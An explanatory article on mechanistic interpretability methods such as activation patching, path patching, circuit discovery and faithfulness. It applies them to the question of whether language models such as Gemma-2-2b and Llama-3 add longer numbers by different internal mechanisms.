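# Do language models solve harder versions of a task by different internal mechanisms?

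## The question and the methods used to study it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Given "12 + 25 =", a good model predicts "37", and given "48210937 + 35526418 =", it should predict "83737355". A schoolchild does both sums by the same procedure, adding the rightmost digits, carrying where necessary and moving left, and the longer sum just takes more steps. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computation a trained network carries out, has methods for investigating whether a language model also uses the same procedure for both.

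There are roughly three possible answers. The model may run the same computation on the short sum and the long one. It may use the same components for both but rely on them to different degrees. Perhaps some components estimate the size of the answer while others work out the last digit, and the model relies more on the estimate for the long sum. Or the model may use a different computation for the long sum.

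The two sums are variants of one task. Variants share the rule linking question to answer but differ in something else, such as size, wording or subject matter. A mechanism is the computation the model uses to get from input to answer. Describing one means saying both which parts of the model are active and what they do.

Researchers mostly explain how models handle short, tidy prompts, because a small model gets those right and a person can work out the computation. If the computation changes as the task grows, the explanation covers only the easy prompts and is the wrong basis for predicting failures on long ones. For this reason, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, treat the set of prompts as part of the definition of a behaviour. They warn that an explanation that fits one set may fit another, but in general does not. Rai,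 Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, object that the usual workflow builds one set of prompts for a task and returns one explanation, without checking whether the model handles all the prompts alike.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and much of the work on their internals builds on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes up one position. At every position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. It starts as a numerical code for the token, and each layer updates it in turn. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which researchers developed many of the methods below, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96.

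Each layer reads the residual stream and adds its output to it. At any depth, the residual stream is the original code plus everything the earlier layers added, and a later layer can erase a contribution only by adding its negative. The experiments depend on each component's output being a separate term in this sum, which lets a researcher replace one term with another and run the rest of the model.

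Each layer has two kinds of component, one of which is the attention head. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and GPT-2 small has 12 in each layer, 144 in all. At a given position, a head computes a vector called the query and compares it with a vector called the key at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and the weights add up to one. The head then copies a weighted mixture of the contents of those positions (the values). Where a head copies from is therefore separable from what it copies, and an earlier component can redirect a head just by changing its query. People say that a head attends to a word when most of the weight falls on that word's position.

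Multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks process each position separately, so they can transform the information at a position but cannot bring in information from other positions. Researchers understand them less well than attention heads. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis and called the omission a major weakness.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

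### Activation patching

The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be followed by "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and analysed how GPT-2 small performs it internally. They measured the model's performance by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts of this type, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

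Patching needs a second prompt to compare with. The original is the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt is a copy altered so that the right answer differs or the needed information is gone, for instance "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". One word has changed, the number of tokens has not, and the right answer is now "John". Suppose the logit difference, still counted as Mary minus John, is +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. (These figures, and the others in this worked example, are invented for illustration.) The procedure then runs like this:

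1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt. When the computation reaches the chosen component, say one attention head in a late layer at the final position, replace its output with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers compute onwards from there, and read off the logit difference.
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

The result stays at −4 if the head has no effect on the choice of name, and rises to +4 if the head's output alone determines that choice. A result of −1 would mean that the patch moved the logit difference by 3 of the 8 points between the two prompts, so the head carries a substantial part of the relevant information but not all of it.

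*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this direction denoising, since clean values go into a corrupted run. It tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising is the reverse and tests whether a component is necessary. The researcher saves values from the corrupted run, puts them into the clean run, and sees whether this disrupts the answer. If +4 falls to +1 when the head gets its corrupted value, the clean run depended on that head, at least in part.

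Denoising and noising can identify different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two hypothetical circuits. In the first, the answer depends on heads A and B together. Denoising one head at a time misses both, because restoring either head in a corrupted run leaves the other one wrong. Noising finds both, because corrupting either head breaks the answer. In the second circuit, either head is enough on its own. Noising one head at a time misses both, because the other head still produces the answer, while denoising finds both.

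Some real models contain backup components that take over when the main ones are removed. Wang and colleagues found a few heads that copy the answer name into the prediction. When they knocked out all of these heads, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads that had been nearly inactive took over the copying. Someone who ran only that test would have wrongly concluded that the main copying heads hardly matter.

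Denoising can show that a late component is sufficient to restore the answer even when it depends on earlier components, because its clean value already reflects their outputs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two together. Restoring only the neuron's clean value brings back the answer, although in an ordinary run the neuron could not produce it without the head.

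The choice of corrupted prompt also determines which components patching can find. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary", as above, finds components that track which name is the indirect object and where it appears. Swapping it for "Alice" removes the repetition, so it finds components that depend on one name occurring twice. Replacing every name finds the widest range of components. None of the three will find a component that does the same thing on both the original and corrupted prompts, such as whatever makes the model expect a person's name at this point in the sentence. When comparing short and long sums, if the corruption changes one digit of a two-digit number but every digit of an eight-digit number, the two experiments trace different things, and their results could differ even if the model adds the same way in both cases.

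Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference as a measure because components that raise the logits of both names equally cancel out of it. They also recommend it because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and so contribute to the logit difference roughly additively. Some researchers overwrite a component with zeros or its average value instead of a value from another prompt. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer values from another prompt, following an argument that zeros and averages push the model too far from states it could reach. Patched runs can still combine values that never occur together in normal use, which can make the results misleading. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, researchers can also move sentences of that reasoning from one prompt to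 another, much as patching moves activations.

### Path patching

Patching a head changes what every later component receives. If a head matters on the John and Mary prompt, it might write "Mary" directly into the prediction, or it might only steer a later head's attention towards Mary's position. Ordinary patching could measure the same effect in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them by testing one route at a time.

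Wang and colleagues, who introduced the technique, pick a sender and a receiver, run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts, and save all the activations. They then run the clean prompt again with the sender set to its corrupted value and every other attention head frozen at its clean value, and record the receiver's input. Because the other heads are frozen, the sender cannot affect the receiver through them, though the MLP blocks in between compute as normal. In a final clean run, they replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one and let everything after it compute freely. Any change in the logit difference must come from the sender's effect on the receiver.

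Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the clean logit difference is +4. Patching the route from the sender to the query of a later copying head lowers it to +1.5, while patching the route from the same sender straight to the logits lowers it only to +3.9. In that case, the sender works by redirecting the copying head and contributes almost nothing directly to the answer.

GPT-2 small turned out to work in much this way. Wang and colleagues traced backwards from the logits, using corrupted prompts that contained three unrelated names. They first found three heads in the last few layers that attend to the indirect object (with an average weight of 0.59) and copy it into the output. They named these Name Mover Heads. They then found four somewhat earlier heads that write into the Name Movers' queries and steer them away from "John". They named these S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for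 the subject of the sentence. The S-Inhibition Heads depend on even earlier heads that act at the second "John" and signal that the name has already appeared. The model therefore finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the one that remains. The full account involves 26 heads.

Wang and colleagues did not patch the MLP blocks or explain what those blocks contribute to the task, although the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the MLP blocks after the first layer.

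Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised path patching from single paths to whole hypotheses. A researcher names a set of paths and claims that only these matter on a given set of prompts. The test feeds the real prompt along those paths and another prompt along all the rest, then measures how much the output changes. If the claim is right, the output stays the same. The average change is called the unexplained effect. They point out that this average can be small even when the effect is very large on a few inputs, which could mean that the model uses a distinct mechanism there. If those inputs are also the hard ones, the explanation is wrong for the harder versions of the task despite its small average unexplained effect.

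### From patches to circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on a set of prompts. Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, over many experiments. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if we count attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes and the connections between them as edges, so finding a circuit for every variant of every task needs to be automated.

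Conmy and colleagues built ACDC (for Automated Circuit Discovery), which applies path patching edge by edge. It starts at the output and works back towards the input. For the edge from component i to component j it computes a score, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, writes in essence as

s(i, j) = M(normal run) − M(run with edge i→j patched)

where M is a measure of performance such as the logit difference. If the size of the score stays below a threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. If not, it keeps the edge and goes on to the edges that feed into it. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, the procedure kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, a figure that appears in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

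Patching takes a lot of compute because every edge needs its own run of the model, and both the number of edges and the compute per run grow with model size. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, therefore estimate the scores with gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output would change for a tiny change to an internal value. Multiplying it by the actual difference between the corrupted and clean values gives an estimate of the full patch's effect. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to estimate the scores for all edges.

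The guesses are rough, with an R² of about 0.27 against true patching scores on one task. The method still recovers known circuits well, because ranking the edges correctly matters more than getting each score right. It fails badly where the output is flat at the clean value, since the gradient is then near zero even if the full patch would change the output a great deal. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) fixed this by averaging the gradient over several points (five, in practice) on the line between the corrupted and the clean input. The resulting scores correlated above 0.8 with true patching scores on all six tasks tested. Most of the recent comparisons between variants use this version, called EAP-IG.

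Exact patching does not always find a better circuit than approximate methods do. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, found that exact edge patching gave the best circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small but a clearly worse one than EAP-IG in the larger Qwen-2.5 0.5B. They suspect this is partly because exact patching is slow and was therefore run on fewer prompts, and partly because both methods score each edge separately, although the edges in a circuit act together.

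All these methods average each edge's score over all the prompts before choosing which edges to keep. If the model uses one mechanism for half the prompts and another for the other half, they still return a single circuit, and Rai and colleagues showed that this circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour on both halves. So a researcher comparing short sums with long ones has to search for a circuit on each set separately.

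### Scoring a circuit

To run a circuit, a researcher gives the model the clean prompt, lets the edges inside the circuit carry their ordinary values, and fills every edge outside it with the value from the corrupted prompt. The model's remaining performance, compared with what it had to begin with, is the circuit's faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C the circuit, G the full model and ∅ the empty circuit, in which every edge carries corrupted values. In the John and Mary example, m(G) is +4 and m(∅) is −4. If the circuit alone reaches +3, then f = (3 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.875. A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and 1 means it matches the full model. Values can fall outside that range. For example, a circuit that omits components that work against the right answer may outperform the full model and score above 1.

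Papers differ in how they calculate the share of a model's performance that a circuit preserves, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues report that their 26-head circuit preserves 87% of GPT-2 small's performance on IOI. They replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, then divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's without subtracting a baseline.

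High faithfulness also does not identify a unique circuit. Wang and colleagues found that a simpler version of their circuit, without the backup heads, was about as faithful as the full one. Searches on two variants of a task may therefore return different circuits partly by chance.

### Overlap and transfer

The simplest way to compare a circuit for short sums with one for long sums is to count the connections, or edges, they share. Edge overlap, or Jaccard similarity, is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. It ranges from 0 for circuits that share no edges to 1 for identical circuits. Two circuits that each took 5% of a model's edges at random would score about 0.03, which provides a baseline for judging low scores.

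In cross-variant transfer, the researcher runs the short sums' circuit on the long sums and compares its faithfulness there with that of the long sums' own circuit. Rai and colleagues count a transfer as failed only if the shortfall in faithfulness exceeds the variation they would expect from the choice of test prompts. The long sums' circuit can also be tested on the short sums, and the two results can differ.

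Low overlap and good transfer can go together. Imagine two circuits of 100 edges each with 25 edges in common. Together they contain 175 different edges, so the overlap is 25/175, or 0.14. Now run both on the long sums, where the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 and the empty circuit 0. The circuit from the long sums reaches 3.6 and scores 0.90. The circuit from the short sums reaches 3.4 and scores 0.85. By overlap they look like strangers, and by transfer they are nearly interchangeable. This happens if the 25 common edges do almost all the work and the other 75 in each circuit add little, or if those others are alternative routes for the same information. (These numbers are invented too.)

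Conversely, two 100-edge circuits could share 90 edges, for an overlap of 0.82, and still fail to transfer because one lacks an edge that nothing else can replace. The edge from the input to the first MLP block is often irreplaceable in this way. When Hanna and colleagues tested the older gradient method on choosing between "is" and "are", the method underrated this edge, and its circuits stayed completely unfaithful until they contained about a thousand edges.

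Hanna and colleagues also measured how well overlap predicts transfer across a set of tasks in GPT-2 small. Transfer had a correlation of 0.83 with the share of edges in common and 0.86 with the share of nodes, but much of that comes from pairs of circuits that share almost nothing or almost everything. Overlap predicts transfer poorly for pairs in between. For example, the circuit for naming a category (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems") and the circuit for matching capitals to countries had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference. The category circuit was also much larger than the others, which probably helped it transfer, so one-way transfer may reflect circuit size more than mechanisms.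 In this middle range, both overlap and transfer are weak evidence unless the circuits are of similar size, and transfer is the more informative of the two.

Comparing circuits has a practical advantage over patching from the short sum into the long one. Patching between prompts usually requires them to line up token for token, and Wang and colleagues guaranteed this by choosing only names, places and objects that are a single token long. An eight-digit sum generally has more tokens than a two-digit one, but a circuit that lists heads and MLP blocks without tying them to positions runs on prompts of any length.

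### What "a different mechanism" can mean

The claim that a model solves long sums by a different mechanism could mean several things, and the measurements above are more relevant to some of them than to others.

One claim is that the model uses different components for harder versions of a task. Edge overlap tests this directly, and transfer tests whether the change in components matters for the answer. Neither shows what the components compute. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state that what they call localisation finds which parts of a network matter and does not consider what those parts do.

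A stronger claim is that the model follows a different algorithm, which can't be inferred from the components alone. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Mover Heads, several of the replacement heads behaved much like the originals, so different components carried out the same step of the algorithm. Some of the other heads in their circuit were induction heads, which other researchers had described as continuing a repeated pattern (after "A B … A", predict "B"). In IOI their output marks where the repeated name stands, so a familiar component can take on another role when the task changes, though Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

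Testing for an algorithm requires a hypothesis about its intermediate steps. An interchange intervention is activation patching guided by such a hypothesis. The researcher hypothesizes that a particular internal value represents a particular variable, and predicts the exact wrong answer that a patch should produce. Mueller and colleagues give an example with addition. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so a 1 carries into the tens, while 30 + 47 has no carry. If the model stores the carry somewhere, then taking that value from the run on 30 + 47 and inserting it into the run on 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42, and change nothing else.

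The results were poor. In Llama-3.1 8B, which gets about 95% of such additions right, the best method at the best layer produced the predicted answer 66% of the time, which Mueller and colleagues consider only a faint sign of success. In Gemma-2 2B, they report results at chance. The model could still compute a carry, because they searched only at the last token and at the end of the second number, and the information could be spread over several places. But the results show how much harder it is to establish an algorithm than to list components. A claim that a model abandons the carrying procedure on long sums first needs evidence that the model uses it on short ones.

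The mildest claim is about weighting. A model may have several mechanisms running in parallel on every prompt, and harder prompts may shift the balance between them. IOI has a well-measured case. The S-Inhibition Heads send two signals to the Name Movers, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which the signals agreed, disagreed or carried no information, patched them in, and found that a simple sum describes the outcome well:

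logit difference ≈ 2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal)

Each signal counts as +1 when it is correct and −1 when it is inverted, and the name signal counts as 0 when it points to an unrelated name. When both signals are correct, the formula predicts a logit difference of 3.30, and the measured value is 3.55. When only the position signal is inverted, it predicts −1.32, and the measured value is −0.99. The error averages 7% of the normal logit difference. On these prompts, the position signal counts for more than twice as much as the name signal.

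Suppose the two weights were both 1.0 on some harder variant. The same heads would be active and the algorithm would still be to find the repeated name and avoid it, but the model would make different mistakes, because misleading position information could no longer outweigh correct name information. Edge overlap would miss this change because it records only whether an edge is in the circuit, not how much it contributes. Transfer might miss it too, because a circuit that contains both routes stays faithful whatever their balance. Hanna and colleagues suggest a comparison that accounts for each edge's importance, and they ask researchers to publish edge scores with their circuits. Without those scores, researchers can detect a change in weighting only by measuring each route's effect on each variant.

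### What "harder" can mean

Difficulty has two meanings that are easily confused. A variant of a task can be harder by construction, with more digits, people or steps. Rai and colleagues use variants of this type, such as IOI with three people instead of two and sums of three numbers instead of two. A variant can also be harder by accuracy, which means only that the model gets fewer of its prompts right.

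Prompts of the same size can differ a lot in difficulty. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small answered 79.7% of ordinary two-name IOI prompts correctly and failed about one in five, although all the prompts were built alike. Accuracy also depends on the scoring method. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3% for the same model and task, but they counted an answer as correct whenever the right name scored higher than the wrong one. Mueller and colleagues let the model generate the next token freely and got 92%.

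The two meanings can even conflict. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the middle of the IOI prompt, such as "Mary had a good day", between the part that introduces John and Mary and the part in which John hands something over. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When they used an equally long prompt with a middle sentence about John instead, the logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64. The drop therefore came from repeating the right name, not from the extra length. This makes sense for a circuit that works by discarding repeated names, though Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand what happens in these prompts. It looks more like the same mechanism working less well than like the model switching to another.

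Defining difficulty by accuracy also creates a measurement problem. If a model fails most prompts, it may have no mechanism for producing the right answer. GPT-2 small, for example, scored 0.00 on addition in Mueller and colleagues' tests, so it would make little sense to look for its addition circuit there. Faithfulness scores become unstable even before accuracy falls that low, because the formula for faithfulness, f, divides by the model's own margin over the baseline. An error of 0.1 in the circuit's logit difference shifts f by 0.025 when the margin is 4.0, but by 0.5 when the margin is 0.2. A circuit may therefore seem to fail on the harder variant only because the model's margin is small.

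The common remedy is to study only what the model gets right. Rai and colleagues restrict each model to tasks on which it is reasonably accurate, and Mueller and colleagues drop every wrongly answered example from tests like the one with the carry. This keeps the measurements stable, but it also removes the prompts most likely to reveal a change of mechanism. For example, if a model gets 30% of its eight-digit sums right, the sums a researcher keeps may well be those that needed few carries, which are the long sums most like short ones.

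## Addition with more digits

Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) made the first direct claim that a language model changes its method as sums get longer, in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*. They studied Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and concluded that it uses substantially different computations for closely related kinds of addition; their abstract gives the example of four-digit versus eight-digit addition. Their results, and those of a larger follow-up by one of them, show that the important components do vary between kinds of sum, but mostly with the relative lengths of the two numbers and much less with the length of the sum.

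### Sixty-four kinds of sum

Sun and colleagues would expect a strong learner to add eight-digit numbers the way it adds four-digit ones, and they call this property algorithmic stability. Formally, a model m is ε-algorithmically stable across a set of tasks T if, for all tasks t and t′ in T,

sup ρ(alg(m, t), alg(m, t′)) ≤ ε

Here alg(m, t) is the smallest circuit that explains the model's behaviour on task t, ρ is a distance between circuits, and sup gives the largest distance between the circuits for any two tasks. If the circuits for two tasks are at least ε apart, the model goes through an "algorithmic phase transition" between those tasks. This definition equates an algorithm with a circuit, so a change of components counts as a change of algorithm even if the new components do the same job. The paper gives no value for ε and relies on plots to judge the distances.

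The tasks were the 64 classes of m-digit plus n-digit addition, with m and n running from 1 to 8. Each prompt began with two solved sums from the same class. Before examining the model's internals, the researchers measured its accuracy on 1,000 sums per class. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, but it fell less when one number had a single digit. It was also higher when the longer number came first. From this pattern, they guessed that the sums fell into three groups. In symmetric sums both numbers have the same number of digits, in boundary sums one number has a single digit, and interior sums are all the others.

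They then used denoising to look for the circuits. For each class, they took 1,000 pairs of sums with different answers and patched one attention head at a time. A head scored highly if its clean output restored much of the probability of the clean sum's answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. They didn't patch MLP blocks, reasoning that heads manipulate the tokens while MLP blocks mainly retrieve facts.

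A few heads mattered everywhere, among them head 0 in the first layer and head 7 in the last. Others marked a group (12.2 means head 2 in layer 12):

- Symmetric sums relied on heads 12.2, 12.4 and 17.7, and most of their influential heads were in layers 14 to 17.
- Boundary sums had one cluster of influential heads early in the model and another late. When the longer number came first, heads 5.5, 5.6, 14.3 and 14.7 stood out. When it came second, many more heads took part.
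- Interior sums spread their influence across the whole model and used many of the middle-layer heads from the other two groups.

The circuit for adding two one-digit numbers was unlike any of the others. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model has memorized these answers and that the other circuits use this one repeatedly, but they did not test either idea.

They compared classes by correlating the head scores of every pair. They also drew a map with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a plane. Classes from the same group mostly landed together. However, distances between groups on a t-SNE map mean little, and their low perplexity setting of 3 tends to produce small clumps. They say they have not worked out which algorithm each group uses.

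### Scoring every connection

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) studies the same model and the same 64 classes with a finer method that also covers the MLP blocks. The method scores each of the model's more than 79,000 edges by how much disabling it changes the model's predictions on average, summed over the tokens of the answer. Sun estimates these scores with EAP-IG, the gradient method of Hanna and colleagues, and calls the full list a soft circuit because every edge gets a score, instead of some edges being included and others excluded.

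To compare two classes, he ranks the edges by importance in each and computes Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A model is circuit stable on a task if the average correlation between the task's subtasks exceeds a chosen threshold. Two subtasks are equivalent if the correlation between them reaches a threshold α.

At α = 0.6 the 64 classes fell into roughly five families: numbers of equal length, numbers one digit apart, a longer first number, a longer second number, and a second number with a single digit. At 0.4 there was only one family, which Sun takes as a sign that all the classes draw on a common set of components. Between 0.5 and 0.53, sums with a longer first number separated from those with a longer second number. As α approached 1, every class became its own family. Most of the splitting (80% of the families) happened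 between 0.58 and 0.79, so the count of five depends heavily on the choice of α.

Sun links the families to the model's mistakes. Swapping the two numbers changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some classes, although a model that treated a + b and b + a as the same could do equally well in either order. Accuracy also dropped steeply between neighbouring classes in different families, such as 6+6 and 6+7 digits.

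Sun ran a similar study on Boolean expressions with phi-1.5, a model of 1.5 billion parameters. In expressions that contain only "not", extra parentheses leave the answer unchanged, so the same circuit should work with or without them. But the circuits differed significantly, and adding parentheses cut accuracy by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer. For example, "not False and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. The circuits differed here too, but accuracy stayed steady. Sun counts the first difference as a failure and the second as proper behaviour. That is reasonable, but it means a difference between circuits can't predict failure unless one already knows whether the task calls for a difference.

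A third study looked at chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-2-9b judged sports statements such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" (false, since he is a footballer). Sun split the statements at random into five parts and compared the soft circuits of the parts. The circuits resembled one another significantly more with chain of thought than without it. The parts differed only by chance, so this comparison measures how much the scores vary from sample to sample, as Sun acknowledges. It doesn't show whether chain of thought makes a model treat hard and easy statements alike. Chain of thought also gives the scores many more tokens to draw on than a short answer, which alone could make them vary less.

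### Do the families amount to different methods?

The five families correspond to the relative lengths of the two numbers. Sums of 4+4 digits and 8+8 digits both belong to the equal-length family, and to the symmetric group in the 2024 study. By the studies' own groupings, the pair in the 2024 abstract is therefore an example of the mechanism staying the same as the numbers get longer. Sun also built rough circuits from the 200 highest-scoring components of several classes. The circuits for 7+7 and 8+8 digits shared many components, while the circuit for 2+7 digits differed from the others, although its sums are shorter.

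Within the equal-length family, accuracy declined smoothly with the number of digits. One procedure repeated for every digit would produce this pattern, since each repetition is another chance of a mistake. Sun fitted the curve

accuracy = b − c × 0.95^(ax)

where x is the total number of digits, 0.95 is the model's accuracy on one-digit sums, and a, b and c are free. The fit was almost perfect (R² above 0.99), but a curve with three free constants will fit nearly any smooth decline across eight classes. A gradual shift from one mechanism to another could look the same. Still, there is no sudden break in accuracy between 4+4 and 8+8 digits that would need a new mechanism to explain it.

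Copying could explain the families. In 95% of sums of an eight-digit number and a one-digit number, the answer keeps the first six digits of the longer number, because a carry reaches them only if the ones column overflows and the longer number's tens digit is 9. When both numbers have eight digits, every digit of the answer requires addition. Both studies combine their scores over all the answer's tokens, so they largely measure copying for 8+1 digits and adding for 8+8 digits. The important components would therefore differ even if the model always added two digits in the same way. Whether this counts as a different mechanism depends partly on the definition, but it is very different from having separate algorithms for short and long sums.

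Gemma 2 models tokenize numbers one digit at a time, so an eight-digit answer takes at least eight predictions. For each prediction, the model has to find the matching digits in the two numbers. If the numbers have equal length, matching digits are in the same position counting from the start. Otherwise their positions differ by the difference in length. The families may therefore reflect how the model finds digits, which would also help explain why the order of the numbers affects accuracy. Llama 3 models put up to three digits into one token, so one-, two- and three-digit numbers would be much more alike as input, and the same experiment might produce different families.

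Low accuracy affects the two studies differently. The 2024 scores track the probability of the right answer, which is small in the classes the model mostly gets wrong, so the scores there are noisier. The 2025 scores compare the model's predictions with and without an edge, whether or not the predictions are right. They can still be measured on hard sums, but they may rank edges by how much each contributes to the model's mistakes. Neither study describes removing the sums the model got wrong.

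A correlation of 0.6 is also hard to interpret. In Sun's ranking, the order of tens of thousands of nearly irrelevant edges counts as much as the order of the few hundred that matter. Even two random samples of the same class would not produce identical rankings. In the sports study, the similarity between random parts was below 1 without chain of thought, since chain of thought raised it. Sun reports no such comparison within a class for addition, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap between 0.6 and 1 is due to chance.

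Neither study reports running the circuit from one class on the sums of another, which would have been the most direct check. Sun accepts that two different circuits may carry out the same procedure. He regards this as a strength of his measure, because a model with duplicate mechanisms is more complex than necessary and so should generalise less well. That is a reason to prefer models with similar circuits, but no reason to think that Gemma-2-2b adds eight-digit numbers by a different method.

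### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, chiefly Llama3-8B, do arithmetic on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They chose numbers small enough for each answer to fit into one token and kept only prompts the model got right. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.96. In it, a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLP blocks in the middle and later layers compute the answer. The MLP blocks affected the answer more than the heads did, so Sun and colleagues (2024), who patched only heads, may have missed most of the arithmetic.

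The computation in those blocks depends on relatively few neurons (the individual units of an MLP block). About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to answer correctly. Each neuron tends to respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of answers that fit it. For example, one becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to an even first number, or to a result that leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. No single neuron determines the answer to 226 − 68, but many slightly raise the score of 158, and together they give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

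They matched 91% of the most important neurons to a rule of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts that rule applied to, and by less on other prompts. So the rules affect the answers, and several rules apply to each prompt.

On this account, two equally difficult sums can use different neurons because different rules apply to them. A sum with a result near 160 and one with a result near 900 would have few neurons in common, although the model solves both by the same principle.

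Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 prompts the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. If the prompts a model fails count as harder, it seems to handle harder prompts with the same mechanism, working more weakly. But they studied only models that put several digits in one token, and they warn that models that read single digits may work differently.

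In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) identified separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits in three-digit sums without carries. They then swapped one group's activity between two sums. For example, putting the activity of the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should give 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The groups were large, covering on average about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer. Many of the heuristics fitted into these groups. A neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group.

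They also examined Gemma 2 9B, a larger relative of the model in both Sun studies. When it predicts the hundreds digit, most MLP neurons in its later layers are sensitive to the hundreds column. A smaller group responds to the tens column for a few layers, and none responds to the units. This suggests that Gemma works out one digit at a time and checks the column to the right for a carry. If so, a longer sum would repeat this step more times.

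### Carrying

Carrying is difficult for a model that writes the leftmost digit first, because a carry can start at the far right. In 147 + 255, the first digit of the answer is 4 only because the units carry into the tens and the tens then carry into the hundreds. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models use only the next column to the right to predict a carry. If the digits in that column add up to 8 or less, the model predicts no carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, it predicts one. If they add up to exactly 9, as 4 and 5 do here, it has to guess.

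Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B did struggle with the first digit when the next column added up to 9, and did well otherwise. Llama-3-8B failed in the same way on six-digit numbers, which are two tokens each. Its accuracy dropped sharply on the last digit of the first token when the carry began two columns further right, but not when it began in the next column. The same shortcut therefore explains errors on both three-digit and six-digit numbers. It also predicts the decline in accuracy when models add more than two numbers.

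The prediction matches Gemma's accuracy less closely than the paper suggests. The paper predicts 97.4% accuracy on the first digit, close to Gemma's 97.1% without a worked example and 98.0% with one, but its calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common. With random digits, one pair in ten sums to 9, so a model that guesses in those cases should get about 95% right. Gemma does better, so it probably uses some information from columns further away.

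Even so, a fixed method like this shortcut can make accuracy decline steadily as the numbers get longer. If a model gets each digit that depends on a possible chain of carries wrong 5% of the time and makes no other mistakes, it gets roughly 86% of four-digit sums right and 70% of eight-digit sums.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose a graded version of the idea, in which the model estimates a continuous quantity and rounds it down to get the carry. The next column to the right contributes a tenth of its digit sum, the one after that a hundredth, and so on. For the first digit of 147 + 255, the quantity is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, so a slight underestimate would lose the carry. For 147 + 293 it is 1.40, so losing the carry would take a larger error. The model's internal values lined up with this quantity,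 and its errors clustered where the quantity was close to a whole number. The proposal would explain why distant columns have a small influence and why mistakes are so often off by one, without requiring a second mechanism for difficult carries.

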